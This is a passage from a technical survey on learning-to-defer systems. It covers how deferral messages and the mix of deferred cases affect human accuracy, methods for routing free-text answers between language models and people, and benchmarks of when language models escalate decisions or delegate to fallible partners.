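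Seeing the model's answer alone lowered human accuracy overall because it swayed people more when the model was wrong. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Seeing its answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photographs it got right and lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so its answer could mislead them more often than it could correct them. They were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure.

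It is less clear why the announcement helped. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each photograph. The experiment may exaggerate the benefit, because the announcement appeared on only half of the photographs and the participants didn't know that the model had deferred the rest as well. In a real deferral system, every case passed to a person would carry the same message, so people might soon stop noticing it. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for other tasks or for experts.

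Hemmer and colleagues found no such benefit. They told one group about the deferral and didn't tell another group, which saw the same kind of deferred photographs. The two groups scored 84.5% and 83.7%. With about 65 people in each group, though, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 points, so they could have missed an effect as large as the one in the Serengeti study.

In a study of clinicians, announcing the deferral seems to have done harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or any combination of these, and each condition had its own treatment. Each clinician first worked through three cases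 without AI. On the next six, some saw an AI score for every condition. For the others, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold a score.

| What the clinician saw | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
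| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. The 7-point fall in accuracy after a deferral could be due to chance, but the 11-point rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. A rejector trained on the clinicians' unaided decisions would therefore underestimate how many patients go without a treatment they need.

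Before they could continue, the clinicians had to confirm that a deferral was not a prediction that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some read it that way anyway, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The clinicians also rated the deferred cases as slightly harder, so a sense of difficulty doesn't reliably make people more accurate. The study has two weaknesses as a test of deferral. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have affected the result, and the clinicians could still see the AI's scores for the other conditions. But it is the best evidence here about trained professionals, and its result is in the opposite direction from the Serengeti study's, so a hospital can't assume that telling clinicians about a deferral will help.

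### When one class fills the deferred set

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a person sees. Pesenti and colleagues found that chest X-rays with a pneumothorax, the rarer class, were far more common among the cases deferred by three standard methods than among all cases. For three other tasks, they then made one class rarer in the training data and measured its share of the deferred cases. The systems deferred about a tenth of all cases.

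| Method | Galaxies | Hate speech | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 53.2% → 91.2% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% |
| Comparing two confidences | 45.9% → 67.4% | 50.2% → 89.8% | 6.5% → 33.0% |
| Joint training with L_RS | 51.3% → 89.7% | 47.2% → 92.5% | 5.6% → 29.9% |

The likely reason is that a model is less confident about a class that was rare in its training data. On the X-rays, however, the rare class remained a minority of the deferred cases. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, at least 84% of the deferred images would still show no pneumothorax. That mix is more balanced than a radiologist's usual list of cases.

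To test whether the mix affects people, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 online participants each sort 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, meaning with visible structure such as spiral arms. All the participants read that an AI had decided to involve a human for these images. One group got an even split, one got 90% smooth galaxies and one got 10%. The images came from the same two pools in every group, so the groups differed only in the mix. The accuracy figures for non-smooth galaxies in the first and last rows, and all the figures in the last column, are approximations derived from the published averages.

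| Smooth galaxies in the set | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Answered "smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 78% | 47% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 57% |
| 10% | 79% | 65% | 40% |

People did worse on whichever class was more common. Total accuracy fell from 75% with the even split to about 65% in both unbalanced groups. The average of the accuracies on the two classes hardly changed (75%, 74% and 72%), so people could still tell the galaxies apart about as well, but they changed how readily they gave each answer.

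Psychologists have long known of a different effect, the prevalence effect, in which people overlook rare targets. Airport screeners and radiologists show it. This effect would lead to more mistakes on the rare class, but people in the galaxy study were more accurate on the rare class than the balanced group was. For smooth galaxies, the difference could be due to chance.

The results fit a test-taker's effect better. Students who have answered "A" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt themselves and choose "B", because they expect the correct answers to be mixed. The participants' answers in the galaxy study also stayed fairly close to an even split. If they had judged each galaxy as the balanced group did, they would have answered "smooth" 67% of the time in the mostly smooth set and 27% of the time in the mostly non-smooth set. They actually did so 57% and 40% of the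 time.

As further evidence, Pesenti and colleagues report that in the unbalanced groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers. This exploratory analysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same pattern can appear even if runs don't influence people's answers. In the mostly smooth set, a long run is usually a run of "smooth", so the switch that ends it is usually to "non-smooth", an answer that was right only about 20% of the time. Short runs more often end with a switch to "smooth", which was nearly always right. If answers were independent and had the accuracies in the table, switches would be right 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five.

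People in the galaxy study could also have widened their definition of the rare class, which would produce the same pattern of errors as expecting an even split. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare and people got no feedback on their answers, they began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue.

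Feedback strongly influences this effect, and the galaxy participants received none. Lyu and colleagues asked novices and medical professionals to spot blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia, and lowered the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% partway through. Both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell when they got feedback after each answer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, the change was small or absent. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar pattern for skin lesions in a large online study.

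Radiologists often know roughly how common a disease is and sometimes learn the outcome of a case, so they may overlook rare findings, whereas the online participants reported too many. The galaxy study is good evidence that the mix of cases can change human accuracy. But it tested crowd workers who sorted galaxies after seeing a few examples, so it is a poor guide to the direction or size of the change in a hospital.

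### Allowing for the change

Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, which could greatly reduce the zero-one loss. In the mostly smooth set, always answering "smooth" would have been right for 90% of the galaxies, while the participants were right on about 65%. But shifting towards the common answer is dangerous when the rare class is a tumour. According to Lyu and colleagues, an earlier study that told people the share of blast cells before each block found the usual neglect of rare targets, even without feedback.

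Training people to interpret a deferral might also help. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used AI decision support before and by 13 points among those who had not. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the clinicians with AI experience were older and more often physicians, so their AI experience may not explain it.

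Another remedy is to balance the mix of classes the human sees. The system could pass on extra cases of the less common class, but the human's work soon grows. A set of 90 smooth and 10 non-smooth galaxies needs 80 more non-smooth ones for an even split, which nearly doubles the number of cases to label. The system also has to guess which class each extra case belongs to.

A hospital could instead insert short sessions of old images with known diagnoses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments that placed short blocks with many targets, and feedback on each answer, between long blocks with few targets. People stayed more willing to report a target afterwards. Such sessions should reduce misses but would probably increase false alarms.

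The most general remedy is to model human accuracy as a function of the deferral policy. Mou and colleagues let the probability that the expert is correct depend on time. In the general model, it would depend on the whole rejector r, so P(m = y | x) would become P(m = y | x, r). Zhang and colleagues' model of fatigue is a simple version of this.

As with fatigue, comparing the model and the human case by case then no longer finds the best policy. Suppose two groups of images are equally common. The model is right on 70% of group 1 and 85% of group 2. In ordinary work, the radiologist is right on 80% of group 1 and 82% of group 2, but accuracy on group 1 drops to 68% when the radiologist sees nothing else.

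| Policy | Accuracy on group 1 | Accuracy on group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer group 1 only | 68% | 85% | 76.5% |
| Defer nothing | 70% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Defer both groups | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The ordinary rule defers only group 1, and its accuracy is 76.5% rather than the predicted 82.5%. Retraining on the new records doesn't solve the problem. Because the radiologist is now right on only 68% of group 1, the retrained system would stop deferring, and its accuracy would settle at 77.5%. The best of these policies also defers group 2, even though the model is more accurate there, because seeing those images keeps the radiologist's accuracy on group 1 at its usual level.

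Learning such a function requires records from more than one policy. A policy has far too many details to learn from them all, so a hospital would have to pick a few that seem important, such as the share of abnormal images and the wording of the message. It would then vary these at random between reading sessions. If accuracy is around 75%, 400 readings at each of two shares of abnormal images would give the difference in accuracy with a standard error of about 3 points, or more if some readers are much better than others. That is enough to detect a 10-point drop like the one in the galaxy study, but detecting a 3.5-point effect, like that of the announcement in the Serengeti study, would require several thousand readings.

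## Language models that hand free-form answers to humans

Most of the methods described so far choose among a fixed set of labels. A language model or a person can instead write free-form text, such as a summary, a translation or an answer to a patient's question. Several parts of the standard method do not work for deciding which of the two should write it.

The softmax and one-versus-all losses score every label and treat deferral as one more option. This works for sorting photographs into ten classes, but language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a 20-token summary from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens could take more than 10^89 forms. Montreuil (2026) notes in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* that existing methods for training the classifier and rejector together cover only classification and regression.

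There is also no single true label y to compare an answer with. "Two tablets a day" and "one in the morning and one at night" may both be right, and a third answer may be right but leave out a warning. Finally, a question typed into a chatbot usually has no human answer on record, whereas a hospital has radiologists' readings of its old X-rays.

### Expected quality in place of accuracy

The optimal rule still works if a grade replaces the count of errors. Let a be the model's draft, which the rejector can read before it decides, and let q be the grade of an answer. The system defers when

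E[q(human's answer) | x, a] − c ≥ E[q(a) | x, a]

where c is the fee for consulting the human, in the same units as the grade. Montreuil and colleagues use the same general form in their work on advice, with any loss for the expert's answer plus a fee.

Suppose that a complete answer to a health question earns 1, an incomplete one 0.5 and a harmful one −2.

| | Complete | Incomplete | Harmful | Expected grade |
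|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Nurse | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.75 |

After a fee of 0.1, the nurse's expected grade is 0.65, so the system defers to the nurse, even though the model gives complete answers more often. This decision depends on the grade chosen for harmful answers. If a harmful answer earned 0 instead of −2, the model's expected grade would be 0.80 and the nurse's would be 0.69 after the fee, so the system would let the model answer.

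### Signals of the model's uncertainty

Four kinds of signal can help to estimate the right-hand side of the rule.

The first is the probability that the model gives to each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which depends on its wording as well as its meaning. Suppose a model gives 40% to "two tablets a day", 35% to "one tablet twice a day" and 25% to "four tablets a day". The most probable wording has a probability of 40%, but the first two answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 75%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, therefore recommend measuring uncertainty over meanings.

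Agreement between samples comes closer to that. The system generates several answers and counts how many mean the same thing. This takes more computation and needs a reliable way to recognise equivalent answers. A model can also repeat a mistake across samples, as the small Qwen model did on medical exam questions.

The model can also state its confidence as a number, which is often the only signal available through a plain text interface. Lin and colleagues tested this on agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. On tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

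A small classifier called a probe can learn to predict whether an answer will be right from the model's internal states, which are the numbers inside the network as it reads or writes. To train a probe, developers need access to the network and usually a set of graded answers, which are hard to collect for open-ended tasks. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) trains its probe on disagreement instead of grades, and reports a better signal than standard internal measures of uncertainty.

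All four signals describe the model rather than the human, so a system that relies on them alone is only abstaining. A model might be equally unsure about a village clinic's vaccination days and a rare drug interaction, while a local nurse knows far more about the first than the second. The system can detect that difference only if it has graded answers from the nurse.

Such data are much easier to get when the expert is another model. *RouteLMT* (2026) uses a small translation model's internal states, before that model has written anything, to directly predict how much a larger model would improve the translation.

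### Certified thresholds for stated confidence

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) examined whether stated confidence can support a guarantee about the answers a system keeps. The study covered eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. It tested them on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.

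The procedure uses 200 calibration questions for each pair of model and test. At every candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the kept answers and calculates a 95% upper bound on the true error rate. If 20 of 200 kept answers are wrong, the bound is about 14%. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the procedure divides the permitted 5% risk of a false guarantee across the thresholds. With 20 candidates, the bound in this example rises to about 17%.

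Only three of the 22 pairs passed at a 20% error limit, and none passed at 10%. With 20 candidate thresholds and all 200 answers kept, a 10% limit would allow at most eight errors, or 4%. The best model got 8.2% of the ARC test questions wrong. It could have passed by keeping only its most confident answers if its confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones well. But the models' median stated confidence was at least 80% in every pair, while their accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%.

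Recalibration can't fix this, because a strictly increasing adjustment changes the scores but not their order. The sets of answers that a threshold can keep are therefore the same as before.

The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. When Shen reused thresholds from ARC on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, one of them by 30.6 points. Both tests were multiple choice, so the results don't show that the method works for free text.

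A valid certificate covers only the answers the model keeps. The largest Qwen model kept 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions and got 14.2% of those wrong. Its accuracy on the whole test was 78.5%, which implies that it was right on about 73% of the questions it would have deferred. Deferring them would raise accuracy only if people answered more than about 73% of them correctly, and the study didn't test any people.

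### A rejector over a fixed language model

Two-stage training avoids the enormous set of possible answers because the rejector only has to choose who answers. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to questions whose answer is a phrase copied from a given passage, so each answer consists of a start position and an end position. For each position, the language model's penalty is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if right. An expert's penalty is a weighted error plus a fee.

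The rejector learns from the true answer to each training question and the answers given by the language model and the experts. Its loss rewards choosing any one of them in proportion to the total cost of the others. Suppose the language model gives the wrong start position, at a cost of 1, and two experts give the right one, for fees of 0.05 and 0.3. The weights are 0.35 for the language model, 1.3 for the cheaper expert and 1.05 for the other, so training favours the cheaper expert.

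The system chooses one party for the whole answer by adding each party's scores for the two positions. The paper's proof that this converges to the best choice fails for the logarithmic loss used in the experiments. Suppose the language model has expected costs of 0.2 and 0.2, and a single expert has 0.05 and 0.45. The language model is the better choice because its total is lower, at 0.40 against 0.50. But adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the costs, so the system compares 0.04 with 0.0225 and picks the expert.

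Montreuil and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B as the fixed language model and a rejector 0.35% of its size. The experts were two ALBERT models that specialise in such questions, not people. They report accuracy comparable to an 8-billion-parameter language model's, using at most a quarter of the computation per point of accuracy.

In another test, where one ALBERT model could defer to a larger one for a fee of 0.25, the method's ratio of accuracy to cost was 12.16, compared with about 3.4 for older routers. A router that deferred every question would also get about 3.4. However, a system can also raise this ratio by deferring very rarely, even if its accuracy falls.

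The method could in principle use human experts, but each expert would first have to answer the training questions. It also requires a single correct phrase to copy, so it covers only the simplest kind of text answer.

### Deferring part of an answer

A model may need help with only one part of a long answer. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) train rejectors for a fixed model in two ways.

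A token-level rejector uses the source text and the answer so far to decide whether the model or the expert writes the next token. The model continues from whatever the expert wrote, so an early correction can prevent later mistakes. The loss for each token has almost the same form as the one Narasimhan and colleagues use to retrain a rejector. It weighs the model's error on that token against a penalty for asking the expert.

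The other method picks one point in the answer where the expert takes over and writes the rest. Each possible point acts like a separate expert, and having too many can hurt training. In the experiments, allowing a handover at every token did worse than allowing it at fewer possible points.

In the main test, a small language model, t5-small, summarised news articles in at most 20 tokens, and the larger t5-base was the expert. The table shows how much each method improved on random deferral, averaged over all amounts of deferred text.

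| What the system defers | Improvement | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary, best method | 0.4% | 3.5 |
| Everything after one point, learned | 2.4% | 4.0 |
| Single tokens, by the model's token probability | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| Single tokens, learned | 7.6% | 0.9 |
| Perfect rejector | 15.5% | 1.5 |

Only the gains from deferring single tokens clearly exceed the variation between runs. A second test involved finding short routes through 50 cities, with an optimisation program as the expert. Handing over from one point onward improved on random deferral by 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for handing over whole routes.

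This training would be poorly suited to a human expert. With 10,000 articles and 20 tokens each, someone would have to supply 200,000 next words, each after a different unfinished sentence. Finishing a draft from one point would be more natural, but the training data would need the same person to finish the same article from several points, and they would remember their earlier versions.

The closest evidence about people comes from an editing study, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), in which 42 professional translators corrected machine translations with highlights on words that were probably wrong. Whether the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by humans differed only modestly from automatic ones, so flagging errors more accurately may not help an editor much. The translators were responsible for the whole text, which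 makes this closer to advice than to deferral.

### Passing the model's findings along with the case

In ordinary deferral, the human gets no help from the model on the cases it hands over. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, object to this, but they also worry that people will stay too close to a ready-made answer (anchoring). They propose having a language model write guidance for every case and leaving all the decisions to the human. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) describes a newer system of this kind. It improved decisions in a simulation, and its developers still plan a larger study with users.

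*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) combines guidance with deferral. Its system reads reports of spinal MRI scans and decides whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the spine. It handles the clear cases alone and defers the rest, passing on with each one the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. The decision is still yes or no, so only the guidance is free text.

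The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model to write example answers and removed those that contradicted the known labels or had other faults. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the rest, and trained a small network to predict the diagnosis from that model's internal states. On 540 test questions, the calibration error was 27% for the stated probabilities and 1% for the small network's. The system defers the cases with probabilities closest to 50% and provides guidance with them. This is a form of abstention, because the system learns nothing about human errors.

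The experts in the pilot study were 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, not specialists, who judged the 30 most uncertain cases. Each answered alone first. Anyone who disagreed with the model then saw its guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they ended up more accurate than the model. They were also better at changing their minds when the model was right than when it was wrong.

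Nobody in the pilot saw the model's answer without the reasons, so the gain may have come partly from learning that the model disagreed. The procedure also couldn't correct mistakes that a person and the model shared. But having people commit to an answer first may have protected them from anchoring on the model's answer. In the Serengeti study, seeing the model's answer before giving their own lowered people's accuracy.

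### When real people answer

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have real people answer the cases a language model defers. The larger ones use fixed rules to decide when to defer, instead of a rejector trained on human errors.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients by text but leaves all diagnoses and treatment advice to a physician. The system gives the physician a case note and a draft message to the patient. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the physicians approved 93.3% of the messages, some after editing. Other physicians judged that these edits improved the diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

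These results suggest that the human side of the rule should be the quality of the edited draft, which can be lower than the original's. However, the physicians were working in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians.

In the field study *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) ran a WhatsApp chatbot for 20 community health workers in Rajasthan for 107 days. GPT-4 answered questions from a collection of medical documents. When it found no answer there, the system forwarded the question to some of a group of 15 nurse-midwives and waited until at least three agreed.

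The system forwarded 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, and only 19 of those got an agreed answer. These answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere. The nurse-midwives had their own jobs to do, and they accepted only 1,491 of the system's 6,915 requests to look at a question.

The expected quality of the human's answer must therefore account for the chance that no answer comes. If each agreed answer were graded 0.9 and each missing answer 0, the average grade of a deferred question would be 0.9 × 19 / 264 = 0.06, even before any penalty for the delay. Accepting one nurse-midwife's reply would have produced many more answers, but without a check on that person's mistakes.

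### When the grader is wrong

Training on free text also requires a person or program to grade the answers. Ramjee and colleagues had a language model grade their chatbot by comparing its answers to 50 questions with answers written by health workers. The chatbot's accuracy was 88% against a doctor's answers, 94% against a community health officer's and 96% against a nurse-midwife's. Two doctors, who graded larger samples of different sizes from their own knowledge, rated its accuracy at 94% and 85% and its completeness at 89% and 95%. The comparisons with written answers gave completeness of only 60% to 67%, probably because the written answers included details that the doctors did not consider necessary.

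A grader that makes mistakes can change the deferral decision even if it treats human and model answers alike. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 70% of the model's answers and 80% of the human's are good, it accepts 69% of the model's and 76% of the human's. The human's measured advantage is then 7 points instead of 10, so if deferring carries a penalty of 8 points, the system keeps questions that it should defer.

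A biased grader can reverse the comparison between the model and the human. Suppose it accepts 40% of the model's bad answers because they are fluent, but only 10% of the human's bad answers and 80% of the good ones because they are short. It then accepts 75% of the model's answers overall and 66% of the human's. More training data from this grader would only reinforce the rejector's wrong choice of the model.

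Simple automatic graders make obvious mistakes. Rayan and Tewari scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. If the reference is "The court cleared the minister", then "The minister cleared the court" gets a perfect score and "Judges acquitted the politician" gets 0.22. For token-level training, they counted a token as correct if it appeared anywhere in the reference.

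Multiple-choice tests can mislead too. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option originally came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program would have scored 24.8%.

Replacing human graders with model-written answers has a similar risk. In *Routing with Generated Data*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained routers to choose among 12 language models, using questions and answers written by other models. As the models writing this data got weaker, routers that used both the questions and the answers got worse faster than routers that used only the questions.

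A hospital can correct for some of this by having careful human graders check a sample without knowing who wrote each answer. If they find that the automatic grader accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones for both the model and the human, a measured advantage of 7 points corresponds to a true advantage of 7 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 10 points. If the rates differ between the model and the human, the hospital has to correct each score separately before comparing them.

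## Whether language models act on a partner's reliability

A trained rejector uses records of the model's and the human's past mistakes to decide which of them answers. Many systems built on language models have no rejector. Instead, the developer tells the model to act when its confidence is high enough and otherwise to escalate, or hand the decision to a human. The model can allow for the human's mistakes only if the prompt or earlier exchanges reveal them and the model uses that information when deciding whether to escalate.

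### How sure a model must be before it acts

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested when eight language models escalate. The models predicted whether guests would keep their hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. Each model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose between acting on it and escalating. Most prompts also indicated how predictable such cases are, for example by stating that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

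Whether a model should escalate or act depends on the penalties. If escalating carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong action carries a penalty of R, escalating has the lower expected penalty when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. With R = 4, the threshold is 75%.

The researchers estimated the threshold each model used in practice by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates and finding the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger of two Qwen models and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so the line implies that they would escalate more than half the time even when the prediction was certain to be right. Size didn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

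The prompts stated no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that swapped one model for another could suddenly send its staff far more or far fewer cases.

The researchers also measured how often each model escalated without the signal, then found the accuracy at which it escalated equally often with the signal. They took this as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. The measure is rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one type of loan application to 27 points too high on one type of comment.

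A model's threshold may also depend on the prompt. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models the same 48 questions, in five equivalent formats, about whether to act or check with the user. How often a model chose to act varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. All ten models also stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

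In *Nudgeability* (2026), inserting one sentence of doubt into Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised the share of questions it handed to a tool from 10% to 45%, even though the sentence gave no new evidence about whether the model could answer the question. With a neutral sentence instead, the share was 8%. A deferral threshold measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour with another.

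### Stating the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to get two models to use the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows how often the models made the better choice by that measure.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
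| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The gain from 62.0% to 78.8% looks better than it is, because a model that isn't given the costs cannot determine that the threshold should be 75%. With prompts that state the costs, more reasoning added 14.9 points for Qwen and 11.3 for GPT-5-mini.

Fine-tuning the Qwen model worked better. The researchers trained it on worked calculations that take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by R and compare the result with 1. With an accuracy of 91% and R = 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. With R = 20, it is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of tests, even on film ratings, which were not in its training data. However, the tests used the same six values of R as the training.

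Without the signal, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. This does little harm with R = 50, because the threshold is 98% and most cases should go to the human anyway, but with R = 4 the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use an accuracy figure, but someone still has to measure that figure for each kind of case.

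Reinforcement learning is another option. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking for help when it needed to, and not otherwise, improved both its requests and its task completion.

### A test in which the human is never wrong

In the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the recorded human choice counts as the truth, so escalating always leads to the right answer and its only downside is the time it takes the human. This makes sense for film ratings, since people are the authority on what they like. It makes less sense for loans, where the lender's approval counts as correct even if the borrower later defaulted. For hotel bookings, the record shows what the guest did, and the data include no forecast by a hotel employee that could be wrong.

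Escalating under the threshold of 1 − 1/R is thus equivalent to abstaining for a fixed penalty. If the human errs with probability e, escalating costs 1 + R × e, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/R − e. With R = 4 and a human who is wrong 15% of the time, the model should escalate only below 60%. By its calculation, the fine-tuned model would still escalate a case it is 70% likely to get right, at an expected cost of 1.6 instead of the 1.2 it would incur by answering itself. The experiment can't show whether a model would lower its threshold for a less reliable human, because the prompts never mention human errors.

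### Partners who make mistakes

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, test how language models work with a partner that can make mistakes. In each of the benchmark's 324 scenarios, the model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or help the partner improve. The prompt states all the costs and probabilities. The researchers worked through every possible sequence of events to find the choice with the lowest expected total cost.

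In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, two of type X with one of type Y in between. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good at it. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. The model can delegate a job for free or pay for a backup that never fails. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, in which case the partner is equally likely to be good or weak at it. On the last X job, the backup costs 3.5 and a failure costs 12.

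If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible reset lowers it to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding on the last job. Delegating that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, so it is cheaper than the backup. If the first job fails, the same steps give a 51% chance of success and an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup is cheaper. The Y job should not affect this choice, because the partner's abilities at X and Y are independent.

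The next table gives the results for seven models. The second-to-last column counts tests of the partner in 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worthwhile. The last column counts first choices that gave up a small saving to learn about the partner in 15 scenarios where doing so was worthwhile.

| Model | Decisions right | All three right | Needless tests (of 32) | Chose to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
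| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

Some of these errors were formatting failures, including at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77. An unreadable answer counted as wrong and ended the scenario.

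A test is worth buying only if some result would change a later choice. In the example, a test of the partner's ability at Y would be useless after the Y job. Of the 108 needless tests that the models bought, 61 had no value, and the rest had some value but cost more than they were worth. In a scenario about an archive team, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later costs by only 0.046. The weaker models also missed useful tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, skipped 8 of the 42 that were worth their price.

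The models also bought too much protection. In one pair of histories, a partner's work had either passed or failed a quality check. The best choice was the ordinary contract after a pass and a more expensive one that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they paid for more than they needed in both cases.

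Learning from ordinary work was hardest for Sonnet and Haiku. In one scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has a lower expected immediate cost than following one adviser (1.837 compared with 1.860), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked, while following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes, although starting that way costs 9.282 over all three rounds, compared with 8.681 for following one adviser.

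Sonnet made the best choice in all seven scenarios when the information came from an explicit audit, but in none of seven when it had to learn the same kind of information through ordinary work. The audit result may not show that Sonnet recognised the value of information, because a model that bought nearly every test on offer would get the same score.

### What exact probabilities changed

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states. Among decisions with the same history and a readable answer both with and without the probabilities, this corrected 18 wrong choices across the seven models and made 10 correct choices wrong. GPT-6 Luna had four choices corrected and three made wrong, and Haiku had six corrected and five made wrong.

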